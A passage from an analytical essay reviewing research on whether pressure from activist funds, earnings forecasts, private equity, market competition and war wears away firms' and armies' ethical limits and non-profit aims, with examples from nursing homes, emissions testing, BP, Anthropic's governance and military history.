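DesJardine and Durand (2020), in *Disentangling the effects of hedge fund activism*, looked beyond profit and jobs to companies' environmental and social records. They compared 1,324 companies that funds had targeted between 2000 and 2016 with 7,670 others, and also with 1,324 of similar size and finances in the same industries. DesJardine and Durand give these average changes:

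| | Early change | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Market value | up 7.7% (year 1) | down 9.7% |
| Employees | down 4.5% (year 1) | down 7.0% |
| Research and development | down 6% (year 1) | down 9% |
| Social performance | down 18% (year 2) | down 25% |

The chief executive of a large multinational said that, in response to a fund's arrival, managers were ordered to work only on things that directly affected short-term profit for nine months. The order temporarily made short-term profit almost the only objective managers could pursue.

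The social figures are ambiguous because they are relative. *Activist Hedge Funds*, from HEC Paris, describes the 25% as a gap between targets and similar companies. The companies without activist funds were steadily improving, so a target that stood still would have fallen behind. The funds may therefore have stopped new social projects more often than they ended old ones.

Funds also seem to look for companies with expensive social programs. The New York Times reported in *Companies that spend on social causes risk hedge fund challenge* (2020) that an American company has about a 3% chance of becoming a target, and that the chance nearly doubles for the biggest spenders on social responsibility. DesJardine suggested that funds take such spending as a sign of waste. Pursuing other aims is therefore risky for managers even before any fund arrives. This targeting also makes the table harder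 to interpret, because a company that spent unusually heavily on social programs one year will probably spend less the next, whoever owns its shares.

### One cent short

Firms can also come under pressure to meet analysts' forecasts of their earnings per share, because missing a forecast can lower the share price. eBay's shares fell 22% after its earnings for the last quarter of 2004 were one cent per share below the forecast.

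Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix*, tested whether workers are injured more often when companies are under pressure to meet earnings forecasts. They combined American injury records with company accounts and looked at companies that exactly met or barely beat the forecast, because these were the most likely to have strained to reach it. The injury rate at these companies was about 12% higher than at others. Their injuries were associated with cuts in optional spending, which can include safety training, and with higher output per worker, which suggests that people were working faster or longer.

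Pollution follows a similar pattern. American companies release about 15% more toxic chemicals in years when they meet the earnings forecast or beat it by at most two cents a share. Production doesn't rise unusually in those years, and companies that beat the forecast comfortably show no such increase. Some filters are easy to switch off and on again. One large chip maker would have had to spend about 10 cents a share to remove the extra hydrogen fluoride it released in such a year.

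Companies with good environmental ratings pollute less overall, but their emissions rise more in years when they need to meet an earnings forecast. In Wiener's terms, their restraint looks like a preference rather than a constraint. Sulfur dioxide emissions, which American authorities monitor in real time, don't rise in those years.

These managers are protecting today's share price, as Stein feared, at the expense of shareholders who keep their shares. Suppose a dye company with 10 million shares is about to earn 99 cents a share, and analysts expect €1. Canceling €100,000 of safety training closes the gap. If that leads to €150,000 of accident costs next year, the owners lose €50,000 overall. But if missing the forecast would take 5% off a €20 share price, an owner who plans to sell this month is much better off if the company cancels the training.

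The safety training is worth the same to the company whether its earnings are one cent or ten cents from the forecast, so a manager who cared only about long-run value would have no reason to cancel it just because the gap was small. The clustering of injuries around the forecast therefore suggests that managers are pursuing the forecast itself. The neglect of safety needn't be deliberate, since Caskey and Ozel think people under pressure may lose sight of it. Managers seem to protect workers better when injuries cost the company more. The link between injuries and the forecast is weaker where unions are strong, where injuries raise the cost of workers' compensation more, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk.

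Getting rid of analysts probably wouldn't help, since they set the targets but also challenge companies on how they reach them. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* finds that injury rates are lower at companies that more analysts follow. *Analyst Coverage and Corporate Environmental Policies*, by Jing, Keasey and colleagues, finds that companies pollute more after losing analysts.

### Who dies in a nursing home

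Private equity funds don't have to persuade other shareholders, because they buy whole companies. They often borrow much of the price and aim to sell at a profit within several years. They owned less than 1% of America's skilled nursing homes in 2005 and 9% by 2015, according to NBER's *How Patients Fare When Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes* (2021). Patients find it hard to judge their care or move elsewhere, and the government pays for much of that care, so an owner may be able to cut quality without losing much income.

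*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) estimates that private equity ownership raises patients' mortality by 11%, or about 14 deaths for every 12.5 that would otherwise have occurred.

A simple comparison of death rates could hide this, because these homes admit healthier patients. Suppose half of a home's patients are low-risk and half are high-risk, and 5% of the first group and 20% of the second die. The home's death rate is 12.5%. After a fund buys it, the risk rises by a tenth for both groups, to 5.5% and 22%, but 70% of its patients are now low-risk. Its death rate falls to about 10.5%, even though care has become more dangerous for both groups.

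The researchers used distance to separate the effect of the nursing home from differences in how ill its patients were. People tend to choose a home near where they live, so patients who live close to a fund-owned home are more likely to enter it. If distance has nothing to do with how ill people are, researchers can estimate the home's effect by comparing survival among people who live nearer and farther away. The 2021 version, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, explains that the researchers also compared the same homes before and after purchase, because funds don't pick homes at random. The method could still mislead if people living near these homes became sicker around the time of the purchase for some other reason.

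Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards declined under private equity, which makes the higher mortality easier to believe. Gupta told Knowledge at Wharton that the harm fell on "a subset of patients", so the estimate doesn't apply equally to everyone in these homes. Most American nursing homes already operate for profit, so the study compares stronger and weaker pressure for profit. It suggests that patients can still lose a good deal when that pressure increases in a business that already seeks profit.

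### Oil companies pushed both ways

Elliott Management, a large activist fund, began a campaign at the oil company Hess in January 2013 and won three board seats by May. Over the next two years, Hess sold about $14.1 billion of assets and used $6.5 billion of the proceeds to buy back shares. DesJardine and Durand note that shareholders were up 48.4% by August 2014 but down 5.4% by February 2020. The oil price collapsed between those dates, so the reversal is weak evidence against Elliott's campaign.

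BP's case involves a more obvious social aim. In 2020 it planned to cut its oil and gas output by 40% by 2030 and to invest heavily in low-carbon energy. In February 2023 it reduced the planned cut to 25%. News of Elliott's stake broke in early February 2025, and on February 26 BP announced that it would raise oil and gas spending to about $10 billion a year and cut planned spending on the energy transition by more than $5 billion a year, to between $1.5 billion and $2 billion. Its chief executive, Murray Auchincloss, said that BP had gone "too far, too fast".

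Elliott can't have caused all of this, since BP had started to retreat two years earlier and its shares had lagged behind its rivals'. It's also unclear how far BP gave up a goal other than profit. Its managers had presented low-carbon energy partly as a good investment, and a company that cared only about profit would also abandon a bad one. Not all shareholders wanted the change. In April, about 24% of votes went against re-electing BP's chairman, and some large investors complained that they had no vote on the new climate strategy.

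Investors have also pushed an oil company toward a social aim. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a new fund with about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, won three board seats after arguing that the company was unprepared for a low-carbon economy. Large index fund managers, who hold shares in nearly every listed company, supplied many of the votes.

Such campaigns can make money for shareholders. Barko, Cremers and Renneboog (2021) studied a socially responsible fund that worked behind the scenes to improve companies' environmental and social records. Among the companies with the worst records, those the fund had pressed outperformed similar companies by 7.5% in the year after the campaign ended. Engine No. 1 also argued that Exxon's strategy was bad for its shareholders. Shareholder pressure can help a social aim when investors believe the aim will make them money. Neither case is much evidence of whether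 investors would support an aim that costs them money.

### Keeping shareholders at a distance

Before selling any shares to the public, founders can limit shareholders' power with a dual-class structure, in which some shares carry more votes than others. Suppose a dye company has 1,000 shares. Its founders keep 150 with ten votes each, and the other 850 carry one vote each. The founders then have 1,500 of the 2,350 votes, or 64%, so no fund can outvote them.

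The founders now control the company but own only 15% of it. If they spend €100 of its money on cleaner water, they lose €15 and the other shareholders lose €85. The same split applies if they spend it on a private jet, so the structure makes it cheaper for the founders to pursue any aim, whether or not others think it is good.

A benefit corporation has a legal duty to a social purpose, which its directors may weigh against profit, but shareholders usually still elect those directors. The food company Danone adopted a similar French legal form in 2020 with more than 99% of the shareholder vote. In March 2021, after two investment firms had campaigned for changes in leadership, the board removed Emmanuel Faber, the chairman and chief executive who had championed the new legal form. Danone kept its official mission after his removal.

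A trust can take the choice of directors away from shareholders. Anthropic, the AI developer that makes the Claude models, is a benefit corporation. Under the share structure in its filing to go public, ordinary shareholders have almost no control, Fortune reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026). Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and the trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. On almost all other matters, a single share carries 50.1% of the vote, and the seven co-founders hold that share through their own company.

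An activist fund could buy Anthropic's shares and complain, but it couldn't replace most of the directors without the trust's support. The raid in Hart and Zingales's example would fail too, because buying most of the shares wouldn't give the raider control.

The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and can do so without losing the special vote. Someone who owned 2% of a company and gave away four fifths of that stake would personally lose 40 cents, instead of €2, for every €100 of value the company gave up. That equally weakens a founder's financial reasons to put profit first and to avoid costly mistakes. A founder who wants the charities receiving the shares to have more money may still care a great deal about the share price.

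Trustees without stock have no direct financial reason to favor profit, but they also gain nothing from supervising managers closely. Whether they protect aims other than profit depends on who they are and what they are willing to refuse. The protection can also change. The founders' control ends if the number of founders in their holding company stays below three for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

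Protections like these shield managers only from shareholders. A company must still sell its product at a price that covers its costs, and if it needs more capital, it must find people willing to supply it.

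## Whether competition between sellers wears away ethical limits

Owners who control their company can forbid it to pay bribes or hire children, and outside shareholders cannot overrule them. But competitors that do these things can still undercut the company's prices. Economists disagree about how much this pressure worsens companies' conduct, and some find that competition improves it.

### When breaking a rule cuts costs

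Shleifer (2004) argued in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* that people often blame greed for conduct that competition has spread. He assumed that business owners value ethical behavior but treat it as a normal good, meaning they buy more of it as their income rises. A manufacturer that hires children because they cost less than adults can lower its prices. Its competitors then earn less, and their owners become less willing to pay for good conduct, even before they face bankruptcy. The dye works followed this pattern when it cut its spending on clean water from 90 cents a kilo to 70 while it still had slack.

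Bribery spreads in the same way if it lowers costs. Suppose the dye works owes €1 of import duty on the materials for each kilo, and a customs officer will take 40 cents to let them through untaxed. A firm that pays the bribe saves 60 cents and can sell at €6.90, while an honest firm needs €7.50 and must start bribing or close. Neither the officer nor the briber has any reason to report the deal. If the officer instead demands 20 cents for a permit that the firm is entitled to anyway, the bribe raises costs and the firm has reason to complain. Shleifer suggests that such demands are still common, partly because senior officials in some countries auction off the jobs and honest candidates can't afford them.

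He doubted that persuasion could do much about this. Campaigners can press Nike to refuse child labor because its brand lets it earn more than it needs to survive. A small subcontractor has no such margin, and most shoppers want cheaper shoes and don't care who makes them.

Yet Shleifer thought competition probably promotes ethical behavior in the long run, because it drives innovation and growth, and richer societies are more willing to pay for ethical conduct, both as customers and through law enforcement. He also expected richer societies' ideas of what is ethical to become less tribal. But growth makes customers and voters richer without making a firm in a competitive market any more able to bear the cost of ethical conduct itself. Growth can therefore protect an ethical limit only if customers pay for it or governments impose it on every seller, and Shleifer does not estimate how long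 either would take.

### Who can afford other aims

*Corporate Purpose and Corporate Competition* (Roe, 2021) applies similar reasoning to companies under pressure to serve society as well as their shareholders. Roe argues that they can afford to do so only if they earn more than competition would allow. In his example, materials, labor and capital cost a steel mill $1,000 a ton. A mill in a competitive market sells at $1,000, so a social program that adds $50 a ton to its costs will eventually force it to close, though perhaps not until its equipment wears out. A monopolist that charges $1,120 can pay for the program and still keep $70 a ton in extra profit.

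The monopolist's shareholders may object to managers who give the extra profit away, because they paid for it when they bought their shares. If a share brings in an extra $120 a year and investors expect a 10% return, they will have paid about $1,200 more for it. Roe replies that the company can still raise new capital if it can promise the market return. The managers may also have a selfish reason to spend the $50, since doing so could discourage politicians from taking the other $70.

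Some evidence supports him. Wages in American banking fell after deregulation increased competition, and the social campaigns that Barko, Cremers and Renneboog studied succeeded more often at companies with larger market shares. Giroud and Mueller found that wages rose after the takeover laws only where competition was weak. But Roe also cites studies of particular changes in competition that found no effect on wages. And although profitable companies tend to behave more responsibly, their good conduct may be partly why they are profitable.

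Roe allows for social programs that pay for themselves, for example by motivating staff or attracting customers. A competitive industry can also afford an expensive program if every firm has to pay for it, as with a tax. If every steel mill bears the extra $50, the price can rise to $1,050 without one mill undercutting another. A law can make every firm pay, but only if someone enforces it.

### Passing dirty cars

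New York State requires emissions tests for cars and leaves most of the testing to private garages. The state fixes the price, at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete by charging less. Drivers mainly want to pass, because passing saves them the cost of repairs, while the pollution harms everyone nearby.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million of these tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. They couldn't observe cheating directly, so they inferred it from pass rates, since the cars a station tests are unlikely to all be in unusually good condition for their age. They controlled for each car's make, model, age and mileage, as well as the neighborhood and year, and checked whether stations passed more cars when they had more rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks.

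Each additional rival was associated with a 0.089 percentage point increase in the chance of passing. About 7% of cars failed, so this amounts to roughly one fewer failure in every 80. The first rival probably mattered about three times as much. Bennett and colleagues estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure if no station had a rival nearby. This could matter a good deal for air quality, because the dirtiest 5% of cars produce about half of all emissions.

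| Tests | Change in pass rate per extra rival (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Cars from model years 1996–2000 | up 0.25 |
| Cars from model year 2001 or later | about 0 |
| Ordinary cars | up 0.11 |
| Luxury cars | about 0 |
| Established stations | up 0.07 |
| Stations in their first year | up 0.29 |

The difference between older and newer cars is the best evidence of cheating. A mechanic can erase the fault codes in a car's computer, but this also clears several indicators that are set again only after a lot of driving. The test allowed two unset indicators in cars up to model year 2000 and only one in later cars, so the trick worked more easily on the older cars. Pass rates rose with competition only for these older cars. They also didn't rise with nearby rivals at the 442 stations that test only their own organization's vehicles and so have no customers to lose.

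Strict stations lost customers. A driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to come back the next year, and most stations also do repairs, which bring in far more than the test fee. The owner of a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for instance, could expect to spend more than $2,200 a year on service and repairs. Owners of luxury cars are less likely to switch stations, which may be why competition had no clear effect on their cars' test results.

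New stations responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones, but when neither had rivals nearby, the new stations' pass rate was about one percentage point lower. On these estimates, a new station would need about five rivals to become more lenient than an established one. This suggests that standards fell because stations needed customers, not because dishonest newcomers entered the market.

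Bennett and colleagues don't treat their result as conclusive proof of causation, because garages choose where to open, and neighboring garages may teach each other tricks. Fixed prices could also have made the problem worse, since a strict garage can't attract drivers with a cheaper test. But carmakers set their own prices, and Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research linking fiercer competition among them to more cheating on emissions.

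### Good conduct as a way to compete

In *When Necessity Becomes a Virtue*, Fernández-Kranz and Santalo (2010) found, by contrast, that companies in more competitive industries had better social responsibility ratings and polluted less. Ratings also improved when competition from imports increased. They conclude that companies behave responsibly for strategic reasons. A company that can't match the price of imports may keep its customers by being more responsible. Ratings also varied more within competitive industries, as one would expect if some companies compete on responsibility and others on price.

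Cuts in American import tariffs provide a better test, because individual companies have little control over when they happen. In *Does Product Market Competition Foster Corporate Social Responsibility?*, Flammer (2015) compared 254 companies affected by 34 large cuts with similar companies whose industries had none. The affected companies did more for social responsibility afterwards, especially if they sold to consumers. They concentrated the extra effort on customers and employees, not on the environment or society at large. Flammer quotes General Electric's chief executive, Jeffrey Immelt, as saying of the company's environmental program that "it was never about corporate social responsibility".

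Her index counts only a company's good points, so a dye factory that opened a nursery for its workers' children and switched off its filters in the same year would score higher than before. The study is therefore good evidence that competing companies add benefits, but weak evidence that they keep to their ethical limits.

Pursiainen, Sun and Xiang (2023) reach the opposite conclusion in *How Competitive Pressure Shapes Firms’ ESG Performance*, using a different set of environmental, social and governance scores. American companies whose products were more like their rivals' scored lower, by nearly 4% for each standard deviation of similarity, and scores also fell as Chinese imports rose. The link between competition and lower scores was strongest for expensive activities, such as environmental investment and training for suppliers, and among companies short of money, as Shleifer and Roe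 would both expect.

The strength of the competitive pressure may explain part of the disagreement. The tariffs in Flammer's study fell from 2.6% to 1.3% on average, which would make imports only about 1% cheaper. Companies under such mild pressure can still afford to spend money on standing out. Social attitudes also seem to matter, according to two studies that disagree about the average effect of competition. Pursiainen and colleagues found that competition did more damage where local people thought climate action less important. *Competition Laws, Norms and Corporate Social Responsibility*, which covers 48 countries, finds that competition made companies more responsible on average, and more so where social norms favored it.

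### Forty-five experiments

Researchers can't randomly assign companies to competitive markets, but they can randomly assign people to compete in experiments. In a well-known experiment, participants were more willing to give up money to save a mouse's life when they decided alone than when they traded in a market. Later experiments with other designs gave conflicting results. For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues therefore asked independent research teams to design experiments, and ran 45 of them online with 18,123 participants. In one, people earned 10p for each puzzle they said they had solved, and those in the competitive group earned 70p more if they reported solving more than a stranger did. In another, some people competed for a £10 prize before deciding how much of 50p to give to charity.

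On average, competition made behavior worse by 0.086 standard deviations, a very small effect. If behavior follows a bell curve, a random person from the competitive group would behave worse than a random person from the other group about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect.

The results differed between designs by much more than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect varies between designs with a standard deviation of 0.169, about twice the size of the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behavior in about three designs out of ten. A researcher who ran just one of these experiments, with about 400 participants, could expect a result anywhere from −0.477 to 0.308. Even with unlimited participants, the range would be −0.415 to 0.246. No single experiment, including the one with the mouse,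 can therefore settle whether competition makes people behave worse.

If people abandon their ethical limits because doing so helps them win, competition should do more harm where bad behavior improves the chance of winning. Bad behavior could improve that chance in only some of the experimental designs. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference between those designs and the others, but they had limited statistical power to detect one. The experiments also involved small sums and strangers, and no participant had a business to lose. They tested whether competing changes how people behave, not whether markets remove sellers who behave well.

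### What buyers can see and will pay for

Most of the evidence from real markets suggests that competition rewards sellers for whatever buyers can see and will pay for. An ethical limit therefore survives when buyers reward it and erodes when breaking it harms other people instead.

Suppose a dye works must charge €7.50 a kilo to survive, or €8.40 if it cleans its water. If 30% of customers can tell which firms are clean and will pay the extra 90 cents, clean firms can survive by selling to them, even if dirty firms serve everyone else. If customers can't tell, a dirty firm can claim to be clean, charge €8.40 and keep the difference. Once customers realize this, they stop paying extra and the clean firms close. Clean firms also close if customers know which firms are clean but live far from the river and will pay only 20 cents more, even if the pollution does €3 of damage per kilo to people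 downstream.

Nguyen's *Is competition always the hero?* (2026) describes real cases of both problems. The fashion company SHEIN has faced much public criticism over labor rights and the environment, yet its British sales reportedly grew 32% in 2024. Boeing, competing with Airbus, fitted new control software to its 737 MAX airliner without adequately telling airlines or pilots. New York's emissions tests are a harder case, because the buyers know about the limit and want the seller to break it.

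When misconduct becomes known, competition can increase the punishment because customers can go elsewhere. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* reports that companies did worse in their markets after misconduct, but that this effect was significant only if they faced competitive pressure. Fernández-Kranz and Santalo found less pollution in competitive industries, which is harder to explain this way because few customers know how much a factory emits. The reason may instead be that heavily polluting industries tend to have fewer and larger firms.

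More competition doesn't always make hidden misconduct worse, because it reduces the profit on each sale, so a customer gained by cheating is worth less. In the theoretical model in *The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2022), intense competition does not crowd out the ethics of sellers who judge their actions by the consequences, but it may lower the standards of unusually ethical suppliers and of nonprofits.

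An ethical limit that buyers reward is weak evidence that the seller has any aim besides profit, as are good wages that pay for themselves. The seller may drop the limit once buyers stop paying for it or become easy to fool. The same is true of honesty in a sales pitch, whether a person or a language model writes it.

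## What war does to the aims of armies

A country whose army loses a war can lose territory or independence, a far heavier penalty than customers impose on a company. If competition reduces institutions to one aim anywhere, it should do so in war. Armies also have many other aims that the pressure to win could make them give up. Officers favor the weapons they trained on, rulers want an army that won't overthrow them, and most governments have promised to spare civilians.

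### Threats from outside

Kenneth Waltz applied economists' reasoning about competing firms to states in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No higher authority protects states, so each has to protect itself, and those that do it badly suffer. States therefore tend to copy the military methods of their most successful rival. For example, after Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71, other powers copied its general staff, a permanent body of officers who planned for war in peacetime.

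Waltz assumed only that states want to survive, and allowed that their other aims could range from conquering the world to being left alone. His theory implies that rival states should come to fight in similar ways, but may still want very different things from victory. This is a weaker claim than the argument that competition pushes institutions toward a single objective.

He also accepted that states die much less often than firms. Tanisha Fazal reported in *State Death* (2007) that half the countries on a world map from 1816 no longer exist, but few have disappeared since 1945. Conquest has become especially rare. North Vietnam took over South Vietnam in 1975, but Iraq held Kuwait for only seven months in 1990 and 1991. Fazal attributes much of the change to a norm against conquest. She also found that states lying between two rivals were especially likely to die, so even in the 19th century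 a state's death was weak evidence that it had run its army badly.

If war narrows aims today, it must do so mainly through adaptation, as governments change their armies for fear of losing. Barry Posen (1984), in *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, looked for such adaptation in Britain, France and Germany between the world wars. He compared two explanations of how armed forces plan to fight. The first is that they choose whatever suits them and prefer to attack, because an attacker can follow a plan prepared in advance and attacking justifies bigger budgets and more independence from politicians. The second is that governments watch foreign threats and make the armed forces respond. Posen found that the first explanation worked better when war seemed remote and the second when it seemed close.

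Britain's Royal Air Force wanted to spend its money on bombers. As Germany rearmed, ministers grew more worried about surviving an attack. In December 1937 Thomas Inskip, the minister coordinating defense, insisted on giving priority to fighters, which were also cheaper. Britain relied on those fighters in 1940.

The German threat changed the air force because ministers could overrule it and wanted to, but French politicians had other worries. Elizabeth Kier argues in *Imagining War* (1997) that the French left feared a professional army would endanger the republic, and that this fear led France to cut conscripts' service to one year in 1928. French officers believed that such inexperienced soldiers could only defend, and they kept their defensive doctrine even after Germany rearmed and France lengthened service again in 1935. If Kier is right, a domestic political aim shaped how France fought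 in 1940, despite the obvious threat from Germany.

### An army built to prevent coups

A dictator has a reason to want a weak army, because officers who can coordinate several divisions against a foreign enemy can also coordinate them in a coup. *The Dictator's Army* (Talmadge 2015) describes how such rulers promote officers for loyalty, limit realistic training, make all important decisions at the top and discourage commanders from talking to each other. These measures make a coup harder, but they also make the army more likely to lose a war.

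Saddam Hussein ran Iraq's army this way when he invaded Iran in 1980. The army fought poorly, and by the summer of 1982 Iran had driven it out of most of the land it had taken. In February 1986 Iran captured the Fao peninsula, Iraq's outlet to the Gulf. Over the next two years Saddam let part of the army, chiefly the Republican Guard, promote competent officers, rehearse attacks in detail and give commanders more freedom. In April 1988 these forces retook Fao in about a day and a half.

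The dye works' behavior when prices recovered, described in the first section, could show whether the river was still one of its concerns. Saddam's behavior after the war similarly showed that the war had not changed his preferences, because he went back to treating successful generals as a danger. During the war he had relaxed his precautions only in the units he trusted most, and only after more than five years of fighting.

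Saddam Hussein arguably had only one aim, which was to stay in power. Both Iran and his own generals threatened his rule, and he changed the army when Iran became the greater danger. For a dictator, military victory may be just another means to political safety, but outsiders who judge the army only by how well it fought Iran will see political safety as a separate aim that interfered with fighting well.

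### Segregation in Korea

In July 1948 President Harry Truman ordered equal treatment and opportunity in the American armed forces, regardless of race. The Army's leaders resisted, and when the Korean War began two years later, most black soldiers still served in separate units.

Segregation made it harder for the US Army to keep combat units at full strength. In Korea, white units lost men faster than white replacements arrived, and under segregation the Army couldn't fill the gaps with surplus men from black units. Some commanders started putting black soldiers into white units without waiting for a change of policy. By May 1951 about 61% of the infantry companies in the Eighth Army, the main American force in Korea, had at least some integration, according to Morris MacGregor's official history, *Integration of the Armed Forces* (1981). The Army approved integration throughout the command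 that summer, and by the end of 1953 nearly all its black soldiers served in mixed units.

In the Korean War, a shortage of men made commanders integrate their units quickly. The Army gave up segregation, an aim that had nothing to do with winning, as premise 4 predicts, and in this case the result was fairer. The Army had also loosened segregation early in 1945, when it was short of infantry in Europe and more than 2,000 black volunteers fought in platoons attached to white companies, but it returned to segregation after Germany surrendered. It did not do so after Korea, and a likely reason is that Truman's order made integration hard to undo.

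### Aims that survived defeat

Japan's army and navy competed with each other throughout the Second World War. Each service arranged its own license to build the same German aircraft engine, and two Japanese companies then made separate versions. The army built its own cargo submarines to supply garrisons on Pacific islands because it didn't want to depend on the navy. Japan had few resources to spare for this duplication. But each service could bring down the government by withdrawing its minister, so no Japanese politician could overrule the admirals and generals as Inskip had overruled the Royal Air Force.

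Nazi Germany is a much graver counterexample. In September 1942 General Curt von Gienanth, the military commander in the General Government, a part of occupied Poland, warned that removing Jewish workers would damage war production and asked for a delay. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, rejected the argument, and Gienanth lost his post. In November 1943 German forces shot about 42,000 Jewish prisoners in two days in the Lublin district, including many who worked in factories supplying the German forces. Between May and July 1944, while the Allies landed in Normandy and the Red Army advanced from the east, German and Hungarian officials deported about 437,000 Jews from Hungary, most of them to their deaths at Auschwitz.

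It is hard to estimate how much the murder of Europe's Jews hurt Germany's war effort overall. Deportation trains were a small part of rail traffic, and the regime also worked many prisoners to death in war industries. But Germany's leaders were willing to accept military harm, since they went ahead after their own general told them the killing was causing it. They considered the killing a purpose of the war, so the approach of defeat gave them no reason to stop.

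The Allies destroyed the Nazi regime, but only after it and its collaborators had murdered about six million Jews. Even if its defeat counts as selection, Germany lost mainly because its enemies had far more people and industry. An institution can keep a ruinous aim for as long as it exists, and its fall may have little to do with that aim.

### When armies attack civilians

Most armies accept some limits on how they fight. In *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, Downes (2006) gives two reasons why states nevertheless adopt policies of attacking civilians. First, a war may take such a heavy toll that leaders grow desperate. They attack civilians to keep fighting while limiting their own losses, and in the hope that the enemy will give up. Second, a state may want to annex land and see the people living there as a threat, both to its troops now and as possible rebels later. Downes's statistical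 analysis of wars between states from 1816 to 2003 supports both.

Only cases of desperation support the claim that competition weakens limits on the means states use. A state that drives people out because it wants their land is pursuing an aim it had from the start.

Britain's blockade of Germany in the First World War is Downes's example of desperation. As the fighting in France settled into a stalemate, Britain tried to cut off nearly all of Germany's trade, including food. Hunger and the diseases that came with it killed several hundred thousand German civilians.

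Downes, in *Targeting Civilians in War*, adds that democracies have been especially likely to attack civilians when desperate. In the 1991 Gulf War and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, democracies killed civilians but did not target them. Downes attributes this to quick victories over much weaker enemies, which let democracies win without giving up their principles. If he is right, these wars show that democracies prefer to spare civilians, but not how much they would risk to do so.

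The length of a war makes such comparisons harder to interpret. Suppose a government has a 10% chance each year of starting to attack civilians, however well the war is going. It will do so in 10% of one-year wars and 41% of five-year wars, even though desperation plays no part. The order of events within a war is therefore better evidence than its length, and Britain tightened its blockade after failing to win quickly.

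Desperate leaders may also be wrong about what will help them win. Robert Pape concluded in *Bombing to Win* (1996) that bombing civilians rarely makes a government give in. Leaders who drop a limit on harming civilians because they wrongly expect that to help come no closer to victory. Sometimes dropping the limit hurts their chances, because an army needs local people's support. Kinsella (2008), in *Targeting Civilians in War and Killing Civilians*, recounts that in September 2008 General David McKiernan, who led NATO's force in Afghanistan, said NATO and American officials believed "one civilian casualty is too many". An officer who cared only about beating the Taliban could have agreed, in order to keep local support.

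### Why nobody used gas

When Britain and Germany entered the Second World War, widely shared limits barred them from sinking merchant ships without warning, bombing civilians or using poison gas. Jeffrey Legro (1995) asks in *Cooperation under Fire* why only the limit on poison gas held between them.

The strength of the rules doesn't explain which ones countries kept in the Second World War. The rules on submarines were among the clearest, and Britain and Germany had both accepted them by 1936, yet Germany abandoned them within months of the war's start. Fear of retaliation doesn't fully explain it either, since each country bombed the other's cities even though the other could do the same.

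Legro argues that each armed service had its own idea of how to win, formed long before the war, and pressed to break the limits that got in its way. The German navy saw submarines as a weapon against trade. The British navy still thought mainly of battleships and had little interest in using submarines that way. The Royal Air Force had built its identity around bombing an enemy's homeland. But no important service in either country had planned to win with gas, so none demanded permission to use it and none prepared for it well. This poor preparation made leaders more afraid of what the other side might do.

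The limit on gas did come under pressure in July 1944, when German flying bombs were hitting London and Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs for a cold-blooded study of whether using gas would benefit Britain. They advised against it, partly because they didn't expect gas to decide the war and so saw little to gain from breaking the limit. Legro's account implies that the first limits to give way under pressure are those that keep an organization from fighting the way it prefers, whether or not that way works.

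### Knowing who is winning

A company learns every quarter whether it made money, but an army may not find out whether its methods work until the war is over. Stephen Rosen argues in *Winning the Next War* (1991) that an army therefore needs a measure that connects what it does each day to victory. Commanders can learn from experience if the measure is sound, but if it is wrong they get better at the wrong task. A wrong measure is hard to replace because the army collects information to suit it and may have none that would reveal the mistake.

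A misleading count of ships helped bring Britain close to defeat in the First World War. Early in 1917, German submarines were sinking ships so fast that Britain risked running out of food. The Admiralty resisted sending merchant ships in convoys guarded by warships, partly because it thought there were too many to escort. Its published figures showed about 2,500 arrivals a week, but these included small vessels making short coastal trips. Reginald Henderson, a junior officer, found that only about 140 of the weekly arrivals had crossed an ocean. If submarines sank 30 ocean-going ships in a week, that was about 1% of arrivals on the first count and 21% on the second. The new figure made the danger look far worse and convoys look practical, and the navy adopted convoys that spring.

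American commanders in Vietnam had no front line to follow on a map. They planned to kill communist soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them, so they counted bodies. For *The War Managers* (1977), Douglas Kinnard surveyed generals who had held commands there, and 61% said that units often inflated the body count.

From December 1968 to May 1969, the Ninth Infantry Division reported killing 10,899 enemy fighters during Operation Speedy Express in the Mekong Delta. It captured 748 weapons, about one for every 15 of the dead. An Army inspector later estimated that 5,000 to 7,000 of those killed were civilians. A commander who wanted a higher body count had less reason to ask whether the dead were civilians, so using the count as a measure weakened restraint on killing civilians as well as misleading the generals.

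Honest counting would not have solved the problem. Pentagon analysts under Alain Enthoven found that the communists chose when and where most battles took place, so if their losses rose too high, they could fight less until they recovered. A high body count showed that they had been willing to fight that month, but it didn't bring the United States closer to exhausting the communists' supply of soldiers.

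This was the kind of failure Goodhart's law describes, and it lasted for years. The United States could tolerate it because losing in Vietnam did not threaten the country's survival.

### Competing for a mention

The German fighter pilots of the Second World War competed with each other as well as with the Allies. They measured themselves by "victories", the number of enemy aircraft they had shot down. *Killer Incentives* (Ager, Bursztyn and colleagues, 2021) studied 5,081 of these pilots to see what happened when the armed forces' daily bulletin praised one of them by name. Fewer than 1,200 of the 18 million men who served were mentioned this way.

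Pilots in the same squadron face the same weather and enemies, so their results rise and fall together whether or not the bulletin praises one of them. Ager and colleagues therefore followed pilots who had once flown with a pilot praised in the bulletin but had since moved to another squadron. In a month when the bulletin praised a former comrade, the average number of aircraft these pilots shot down rose from 0.7 to 1.4, and their chance of dying rose from 2.7% to 4.1%.

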